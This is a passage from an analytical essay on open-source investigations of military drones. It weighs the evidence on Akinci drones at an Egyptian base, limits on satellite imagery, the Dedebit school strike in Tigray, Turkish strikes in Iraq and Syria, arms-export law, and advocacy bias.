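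Zwijnenburg told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), that the drones appeared to be in use because they had support equipment and loading material around them and were in different places on different dates. Binnie took the changing positions as a sign that several Akincis were in the shelters. Both could be right, but if there are several drones, each may only have rolled in and out of its own shelter, which makes the changing positions weaker evidence of use. Binnie's explanation does not account for the loading equipment.

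The Times reviewed videos of a guided bomb hitting a gathering of RSF fighters across the border in Darfur, more than 800 miles from the base. Three weapons experts identified the bomb as Turkish, and one said that only the Akinci had the necessary range. That reasoning holds only if the drone took off from East Oweinat, because an aircraft flying from inside Sudan would not have had to go as far. Officials from several countries also told the Times about the operation, so its case does not depend on the bomb alone.

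It is much less clear who was flying the drones. Walsh and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear if Egyptian or Sudanese forces operate the drones." Zwijnenburg went further on Bluesky, calling the Akincis "likely operated by SAF" (the Sudanese Armed Forces) in a post about the Reuters report. In a post about the Times investigation, he left out "likely" and wrote that the SAF operated them.

Some evidence supports his view. Four American officials and one from the Middle East told the Times that the Turkish drones were kept in Egypt for safety, which would make sense if they belonged to Sudan's army. Some of the Turkish military and cargo planes arriving at the base came from Port Sudan. The army was also already a Baykar customer, having signed a $120 million contract for six TB2s and training in November 2023.

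Other evidence points to Egypt as the operator. A source in the Turkish defence ministry told Reuters that Turkey and Egypt had agreed on a sale of Akincis in 2024. Two Egyptian security officials said two southern airports had received military equipment, partly for strikes to protect "national security". A Western diplomat said Turkish officials had privately defended Egyptian air strikes on the RSF as legitimate.

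On the published evidence, the Times was right to leave the question open. Zwijnenburg may have had information that he could not share, but neither of his posts gave a reason for favouring Sudan's army as the operator, and the claim is too strong without "likely". More pictures of the apron would help little, because Egyptian and Sudanese crews could use the same control station. A crash would not necessarily settle the question either, because a drone carries no pilot who could be identified. In January 2026 RSF fighters posted videos of what they said was an Akinci they had shot down near Nyala. Two experts found the wreckage consistent with an Akinci, but that did not establish who had operated it.

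### Who does which part of the work

Zwijnenburg mostly contributed to these investigations by interpreting images. News organisations brought in other analysts, interviewed officials and asked governments and manufacturers to respond.

| Investigation | Source of images | Who interpreted them | What reporters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Khadim, Reuters | Vantor and Planet Labs; Dempsey pointed out the December image | Zwijnenburg, Binnie, Dempsey | Libya analysts, the draft UN report, requests for comment |
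| Nyala, Reuters | Yale | Yale; Zwijnenburg and Janes checked the type and range | Requests for comment to the RSF and China |
| East Oweinat, Reuters | Vantor and Planet Labs | Zwijnenburg, Binnie | Flight data, officials, diplomats, requests for comment |
| East Oweinat, The New York Times | Vantor, among others | The Times, the satellite intelligence company Ursa Space, PAX | Flight data, videos, officials, the TB2 contract |

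The arrangement suits both sides, since a peace organisation is less likely than Reuters to get a Turkish defence source to talk. It can also make PAX's work hard to trace. Zwijnenburg wrote that PAX had supported the Times with satellite image analysis. The article quotes him on air defences and the effects of drone attacks, but readers cannot tell which findings about the base came from PAX.

Zwijnenburg and Janes also took part in all three Reuters investigations, and the experts in each case looked at the same images. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than if each had worked from separate evidence. Suppose that each of three experts misidentifies one drone in ten, and that their mistakes are unrelated. All three would be wrong about the same drone only once in a thousand cases. But if one image in ten is so misleading that everyone misreads it, all three would be wrong about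 once in ten cases, and consulting more experts would not lower that rate.

Agreement among experts protects against one person's carelessness or enthusiasm, and these experts were selective about what they confirmed. At Nyala, they accepted Yale's estimate of the range but would not confirm the manufacturer. For the Feilong-1, though, the parts seized in Italy add more than a fourth expert would because they are a different kind of evidence.

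### When suppliers withhold images

Vantor and Planet Labs, which supplied the images of Al Khadim and East Oweinat, are American companies with large US government contracts. In spring 2026, Planet restricted images of Iran and the Gulf at the government's request, which showed how easily such a supply can stop. American satellite operators need a government licence, which lets the government order them to withhold images for national security. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), the government has never formally used that power. Vantor also tightened access, but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

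The affected area was much larger than Iran and appeared to include Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza, according to Murphy's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*. The US was concerned that Iran could use the images to target American and allied forces. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreed that this was a risk but told CJR that a two-week delay would deal with it, and doubted an indefinite hold was necessary.

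A two-week delay in the release of satellite images would have done little harm to Reuters' investigation of the Al Khadim drone base, which it published months after the images were taken. But without a series of images, nobody could have dated the antennas or noticed the new shelter. A delay does more harm when investigators are checking a recent strike. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that investigators need to qualify their findings more carefully until recent images are available.

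The satellites kept taking pictures during the restriction. Кенер (2026) reported in the Russian-language *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* that customers regained access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March when Planet reopened its archive in early July. Abdel-Ghani (2026) reported in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that by mid-November Planet had again told customers it was limiting access at the US government's request, and that the companies' restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Libya is not on that list, and Binnie was able to use a Vantor image of Al Khadim from August, but investigators there depend on the same companies.

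Investigators can buy single satellite images from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars. The free Sentinel-2 images would not show the antennas on a control station.

Bellingcat has used free radar data from another European satellite, Sentinel-1, to find damaged buildings. Its Iran Conflict Damage Proxy Map, described in Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark*, uses a method developed by Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer at University College London. The satellite sends microwaves to the ground and records the echo. For each pixel, the method calculates the range that contains 99% of a year of pre-war readings, then checks whether readings taken since the war began fall within it. About one normal reading in a hundred will fall outside the range by chance, so a single outlier is weak evidence of damage. If the readings stay outside the range, the building may be damaged.

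Researchers tested the method on more than two million buildings in 30 cities, including some in Sudan, Syria and Iraq, using United Nations damage assessments. It scored 0.87 on a measure called AUC, which means it would rank a randomly chosen damaged building above a randomly chosen undamaged one 87% of the time. Bellingcat advises users to confirm any result with photographs or other satellite images.

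The map is useful for deciding where to look after a large attack, but it cannot replace the pictures from Al Khadim or East Oweinat because it does not identify aircraft or show who caused the damage. It also updates only once or twice a week and misses smaller damage. Bellingcat found that it showed burning fuel tanks and wrecked warehouses but did not readily show drone damage to the side of a high-rise.

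## Linking drones to strikes and civilian harm: Ethiopia, Iraq and Syria

Late on 7 January 2022, the night of Ethiopian Orthodox Christmas, three bombs hit an elementary school in Dedebit, a small town in north-western Tigray. The school was hosting thousands of displaced Tigrayans, who slept in classrooms and under plastic sheeting in the yard. PAX had found a TB2 at Harar Meda a month earlier, but that showed only that Ethiopia had a drone capable of such an attack. Investigators needed evidence from the school to link a drone to the deaths there.

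### The bomb at Dedebit

Aid workers pulled fragments out of the debris and photographed them on 13 January. PAX and Amnesty International examined the photographs and identified the weapon as a MAM-L, a Turkish laser-guided bomb, according to Politico's *Evidence from civilian bombing in Ethiopia points to Turkish drone* (2022). Brian Castner, a weapons adviser at Amnesty, said it was "definitely a MAM-L".

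The fins gave it away. Citizen Evidence Lab lists the features that distinguish the three weapons then in use on Ethiopia's drones:

| Drone | Weapon seen with it in Ethiopia | What to look for at the rear |
|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | MAM-L | Two brackets and two screws on the fins |
| Wing Loong | Blue Arrow 7 | Two long, pointed brackets on each fin |
| Mohajer-6 | Qaem-5 | Four screws in a square where each fin joins the body |

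Human Rights Watch (2022) also identified a MAM-L. Its researchers interviewed a survivor, relatives of victims, aid workers and medical staff, and verified 38 photographs and six videos. Satellite images showed tents in the schoolyard on 1 January and none on 14 January. Together, the satellite images and photographs showed damage to one school building and two spots in the yard, which fits the three explosions the survivor described.

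The fins could not show which warhead the bomb carried, because all three known versions of the MAM-L use the same fins. Human Rights Watch thought an "enhanced blast" warhead was most likely, based on the crushed limbs and the extent of the damage. Such a warhead kills mainly through its pressure wave and is especially destructive in closed spaces. The warhead's identification is less certain than the bomb's, because it rests on the effects of the explosion rather than a recovered part.

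### From the bomb to the operator

Four claims connect the fragments to the Ethiopian government:

1. The fragments came from the attack on the school.
2. They belong to a MAM-L.
3. A TB2 dropped the bomb.
4. The Ethiopian government operated the TB2.

Nothing suggests that anyone brought the fragments from an earlier strike, and the wounds and blast damage also fit a MAM-L. It was possible in principle, because the fragments had lain at the site for six days and Tigrayans had already shown a journalist pieces of a MAM-L in October 2021. The identification of the bomb is the firmest of the four claims, because the fins are unique to the MAM-L and anyone can compare them with published pictures.

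Identifying the drone from the bomb depends on what else in the country could have dropped it. Amnesty pairs each drone with one weapon, which rules out the Wing Loong and the Mohajer-6. But Human Rights Watch notes that light aircraft can also use the MAM-L if they have a laser targeting system. None of the investigators reported such an aircraft in Ethiopia, so a TB2 is by far the most likely explanation. One TB2 can carry four of these bombs, enough for all three explosions, which the survivor estimated came within about a minute and a half.

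Amnesty's pairing of weapons with drones may not hold for later strikes. Citizen Evidence Lab warned that it would hold only until manufacturers made their weapons usable on other drones. Ethiopia has since bought Akincis, which can carry a variety of missiles and guided bombs, according to JURIST's *Türkiye admits to allowing Ethiopia use of drones*.

Zwijnenburg told Politico that a satellite image from 16 December showed a TB2 at Bahir Dar, from where it could reach Dedebit. Bahir Dar is much closer to Tigray than Harar Meda is, which matters for a drone with no satellite link. But the image was taken three weeks before the attack, so it could not show where the drone was that night.

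Tigrayan forces had no drones, and the federal government was the only party to the war that had acknowledged having any, so it was very likely responsible. It is less clear who flew the drones. Zwijnenburg argued that Turkey could be directly responsible if Turkish crews were maintaining drones that repeatedly hit civilians, but he offered no evidence that such crews were in Ethiopia. Turkish officials did not tell Politico whether their citizens were flying the drones or training others to do so. In August 2024 a senior Turkish official confirmed that Turkey had authorised Ethiopia to use Turkish drones, JURIST reported, which helps to establish Turkey's role as supplier but does not show who operated them.

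The BBC used similar reasoning in Libya, where the operator was harder to establish. On 4 January 2020, an explosion killed 26 unarmed cadets during drills at a military academy in Tripoli. The LNA, which was besieging the city, denied responsibility and suggested that a local mortar shell might have killed them. The BBC's *UAE implicated in lethal drone strike in Libya* (2020) matched the shrapnel to a Blue Arrow 7 missile. It found that the Wing Loong II was the only aircraft over Tripoli that could fire the missile, and that the drone was then operating from only one Libyan base, Al Khadim. It also found evidence that the UAE supplied and operated the drones there.

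The shrapnel is strong evidence against the mortar theory. The case against the UAE depends much more on earlier findings about the base, because the LNA and its ally, the UAE, both had a reason to attack Tripoli. The Dedebit strike had no comparable pair of suspects. The UAE did not respond to the BBC's request for comment.

### The dead at Dedebit

Published death tolls for Dedebit range from 57 to 59. Human Rights Watch reached 57 by combining a list compiled by the displaced community with figures from the hospital in Shire, 70 kilometres away. The community listed 53 people who died immediately, 15 of them children. The hospital received 46 wounded, of whom one child was dead on arrival and three people died later, leaving 42 wounded.

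Politico had reported 58 dead in January, two months before Human Rights Watch published its count, and JURIST later gave at least 59. Neither explained its figure, so we cannot assume that the difference reflects people who later died of their wounds. The state of the bodies is a more obvious source of uncertainty, since some had burned to ash or were in pieces. An aid worker also said that everyone in some households had died, leaving no close relatives to report them missing. The count could also be slightly too high if the community's list already included the child who was dead on arrival.

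Human Rights Watch found no evidence of a military target at the school and called the attack an apparent war crime. It inferred from the repeated strikes that the attack was deliberate. Three guided bombs are unlikely to have hit the same compound by accident, and the tents had been visible from above for at least six days. But the crew could have mistaken the crowd for a military camp. An attack based on that mistake could still be unlawful, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Proving a war crime, however, requires evidence of intent or recklessness. The best evidence would be the drone's video and the crew's orders, which the Ethiopian military has not published. Spokespeople for the prime minister and the military did not reply to Politico.

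### Strikes in northern Iraq

In northern Iraq, the main dispute is often about who the victims were. Turkey has long fought the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed Kurdish group with bases in the mountains there, and has used drones against it since 2018. In its 2023 report on Iraq, PAX described Turkey as the leading user of armed drones for extrajudicial killings in the country. PAX said dozens of strikes in or near populated areas had hit suspected militants in cars, houses and medical facilities, frequently killing civilians too.

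Such strikes are hard to document. In The Express Tribune's *Turkey, Iran deploy 'game-changing' drones in north Iraq* (2020), Zwijnenburg pointed out that many took place in sparsely populated areas, where few residents or journalists could report them. Neither activists nor officials could give a death toll. Iran was also flying armed drones against other Kurdish groups in the same region, so investigators could not assume that every drone was Turkish.

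Witnesses also cannot always tell from the sound whether a drone carried out an attack. People in Qamish, a village on the Iranian border, told The Correspondent that drones usually watched the area for a few hours before a piloted jet dropped the bombs. In October 2019, a 16-year-old tea seller near Sulaymaniyah saw a white trail fall from the sky and heard an explosion. He had heard no drone beforehand, but The Correspondent attributed the attack to Turkish drones.

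Most of the available casualty counts include victims of other weapons as well as drones. In *Civilian Casualties of Turkish Military Operations in Northern Iraq*, the End Cross Border Bombing Campaign, a coalition of civil society groups, counted 88 Turkish attacks between August 2015 and the end of 2021. The attacks killed between 98 and 123 civilians and other people not taking part in the fighting, a total that includes victims of jets, helicopters, artillery and ground troops. Community Peacemaker Teams, a member of the coalition, later counted 344 civilians killed by all weapons in Turkish operations in Iraqi Kurdistan over a longer period.

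Even when a strike is well documented, it may remain unclear whether the dead were civilians. Airwars recorded a strike in the village of Merg Mir on 24 August 2023 that, according to conflicting local news reports, killed either four civilians or four PKK fighters, two of them in medical roles. A satellite image could show a burned car or a damaged house, but not whether the people inside belonged to the PKK. Nonviolent Peaceforce (2026) says the same problem affects residents, because the variety of armed groups in Iraq, and their presence among civilians, puts those civilians at greater risk.

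Turkey says its operations are lawful self-defence. A source in its foreign ministry told VOA in 2020 that they would be unnecessary if Iraq had removed the PKK from its territory. After an attack on a clinic in Sinjar in August 2021, lawyers for the victims filed a complaint arguing that the clinic had treated local people far from any fighting. A Turkish defence ministry spokesman later said the armed forces "only target terrorists", according to Reuters' *As Turkey intensifies war on Kurdish militants in Iraq, civilians are suffering*. Outsiders cannot verify that statement without the evidence Turkey used to choose its targets.

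### What survivors can explain

On 25 June 2020 a missile hit Peyman Talib's shop in a village popular with tourists in northern Iraq. It killed a man in civilian clothes who had just come in. Talib lost her lower left leg, and her five-year-old son was left with shrapnel in his head that doctors considered too risky to remove. An Iranian tourist standing 100 metres away lost an arm. Turkey denied that the strike had hit civilians.

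A good photograph of the shop could have shown the damage and perhaps a missile fragment, but The Correspondent learned how the strike had affected Talib by interviewing her three months later. She could not work, pay the medical bills or bring herself to go home, and her daughter cried in strong winds because they reminded her of the blast. In Qamish, about half the residents had fled, along with all the teachers and medical staff, and the schools were empty. Satellite images of the school buildings would not reveal that the teachers had left.

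PAX had made a similar case for interviews two years earlier. *Human Rights and Human Realities* (Dvaladze, Jansen and Zwijnenburg, 2018) presents the legal duties of states alongside testimony from people affected by American drone strikes in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia. The Yemeni organisation Mwatana translated telephone interviews, and both Mwatana and Reprieve provided further material. The report does not include testimony from Iraq or Syria.

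Its cases show that initial accounts of a strike can be badly wrong about who was killed. Early reports of a 2012 strike in Pakistan said it had targeted five militants, a weapons depot and a vehicle carrying foreign fighters. Amnesty, Reprieve and BBC journalists investigated on the ground and found that it had killed one person, Mamana Bibi, a 67-year-old grandmother. Her grandson said he now feared blue skies, because the drones did not fly when it was cloudy. Dvaladze and colleagues also described relatives who asked for an investigation or an explanation and received neither. They chose these cases to illustrate legal principles, so the report cannot show how common such mistakes are.

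The legal section of the report is also useful for the Iraqi cases. In an armed conflict, a state may attack fighters even if it expects some civilian deaths, provided these are not excessive. Outside armed conflict, it may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat, and the death of a bystander is always unlawful. Even if the man in Talib's shop was a PKK member, he might have been a lawful target only under the rules for armed conflict.

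Harm can also spread beyond the people a strike kills or injures. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that Turkish drone strikes in north-eastern Syria between 5 and 10 October 2023 disrupted water and electricity for millions of people. In Syria Direct's *Turkish strikes on energy infrastructure disrupt essential services*, Zwijnenburg said attacks on oil sites were probably a signal that Turkey could cut off the fuel income of the region's Kurdish-led administration. The choice of targets makes this plausible, but the damage alone does not establish the motive. One oil official said the administration could repair a field but did not plan to, because Turkey might attack it again.

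### Do guided weapons spare civilians?

The best argument for armed drones is that the alternative may be worse. Ethiopia's jets and helicopters were using unguided bombs and missiles, which can easily miss. A drone can watch a target for hours and then hit it with a small guided bomb. Turkey, like Western states with drones, argues that this precision prevents civilian casualties.

PAX partly agrees. Its article on the TB2s at Harar Meda accepted that guided missiles could avert civilian deaths, but cited witness accounts and munition remnants from attacks on civilians. Dvaladze and colleagues had already identified the main weakness in the precision argument, which is that a drone's accuracy doesn't help its crew choose the right person to hit. The bombs used at Dedebit, for example, seem to have worked as designed, which suggests that the problem there was the choice of target.

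Drones may also make attacks more frequent, because they are cheaper than jets and put no pilot at risk. If an air force carries out ten attacks with unguided bombs, each killing two civilians on average, 20 civilians die. If guided bombs halve the deaths per attack but the number of attacks rises to 30, deaths rise to 30. Whether this happened in Ethiopia is unknown. The UN documented 304 deaths from air attacks in Tigray and, to a lesser extent, Afar between 22 November 2021 and 28 February 2022, but this figure does not separate drone attacks from jet attacks. A fair comparison would need the number of attacks by each and the kinds of targets they hit.

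### The case against exporting drones to Ethiopia

PAX argued that abuses by both the Ethiopian government and Tigrayan forces were reason enough to halt all arms sales to Ethiopia. Zwijnenburg told Politico there was "a very strong case" that Turkey should never have exported the drones. Both also relied on the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids a transfer if the exporter knows the weapons would be used for atrocities such as war crimes (Article 6) and requires the exporter to assess the risk of serious violations before approving a sale (Article 7).

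PAX overstated the treaty argument. Turkey signed the treaty in 2013 but had not ratified it. PAX cited Article 23 as a reason to expect Turkey to follow the rules anyway, but that article only allows a state to declare that it will apply Articles 6 and 7 provisionally. PAX cited no such declaration by Turkey, and without one Article 23 created no obligation. Turkey had said in September 2021 that it was working towards ratification, so critics could fairly accuse it of ignoring standards it planned to adopt, but not of breaching Articles 6 and 7.

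This argument is stronger against China, which joined the treaty in 2020 and was therefore bound by both articles when it reportedly delivered three Wing Loongs to Ethiopia the following year. But the treaty leaves the exporting state to assess the risk itself.

A refusal by Turkey might not have kept armed drones out of Ethiopia, which was also getting them from Iran, China and the UAE. Export bans can also backfire, as when the United States repeatedly refused to sell Turkey armed drones and Turkey responded by building its own, partly with imported Western components. In a PAX statement, Zwijnenburg acknowledged that existing controls were too limited in scope and participation to keep drones out of the wrong hands. But a supplier keeps some influence after delivery if the buyer needs more bombs, spare parts and technical help. The case for ending this support to Ethiopia became much stronger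 after the Dedebit strike.

### Can an advocate investigate fairly?

PAX had campaigned for tighter controls on drone exports long before anyone found a Turkish bomb at Dedebit, so it is fair to ask whether that position influenced Zwijnenburg's findings. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch agreed with him, but this is only partly reassuring. Both are also advocacy organisations, and Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on arms sales in the same report. All three organisations also relied on remnants that displaced people and aid workers had collected.

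Readers can check the central points without relying on any of these organisations, by comparing the fins with reference photographs, measuring the drone in a satellite image and redoing the arithmetic behind the death toll. The companies that make the TB2 and the MAM-L had good reason to point out any mistakes, but did not answer Politico's questions.

Zwijnenburg has also published conclusions that did not help the case against drones. In 2020 he found no indication that the Emirati drones in Eritrea were flying over Tigray. In November 2025 he warned on Bluesky that people were mistaking livestock or red vegetation in satellite images of Sudan for bodies and blood. He said the resulting false claims of massacres undermined trust in real evidence.

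Bias in the choice of cases is harder to check. An advocate may examine ten strikes and publish only the two that best support a campaign. Even if both findings are correct, readers would need to know about the other eight strikes to judge how typical the published cases are.
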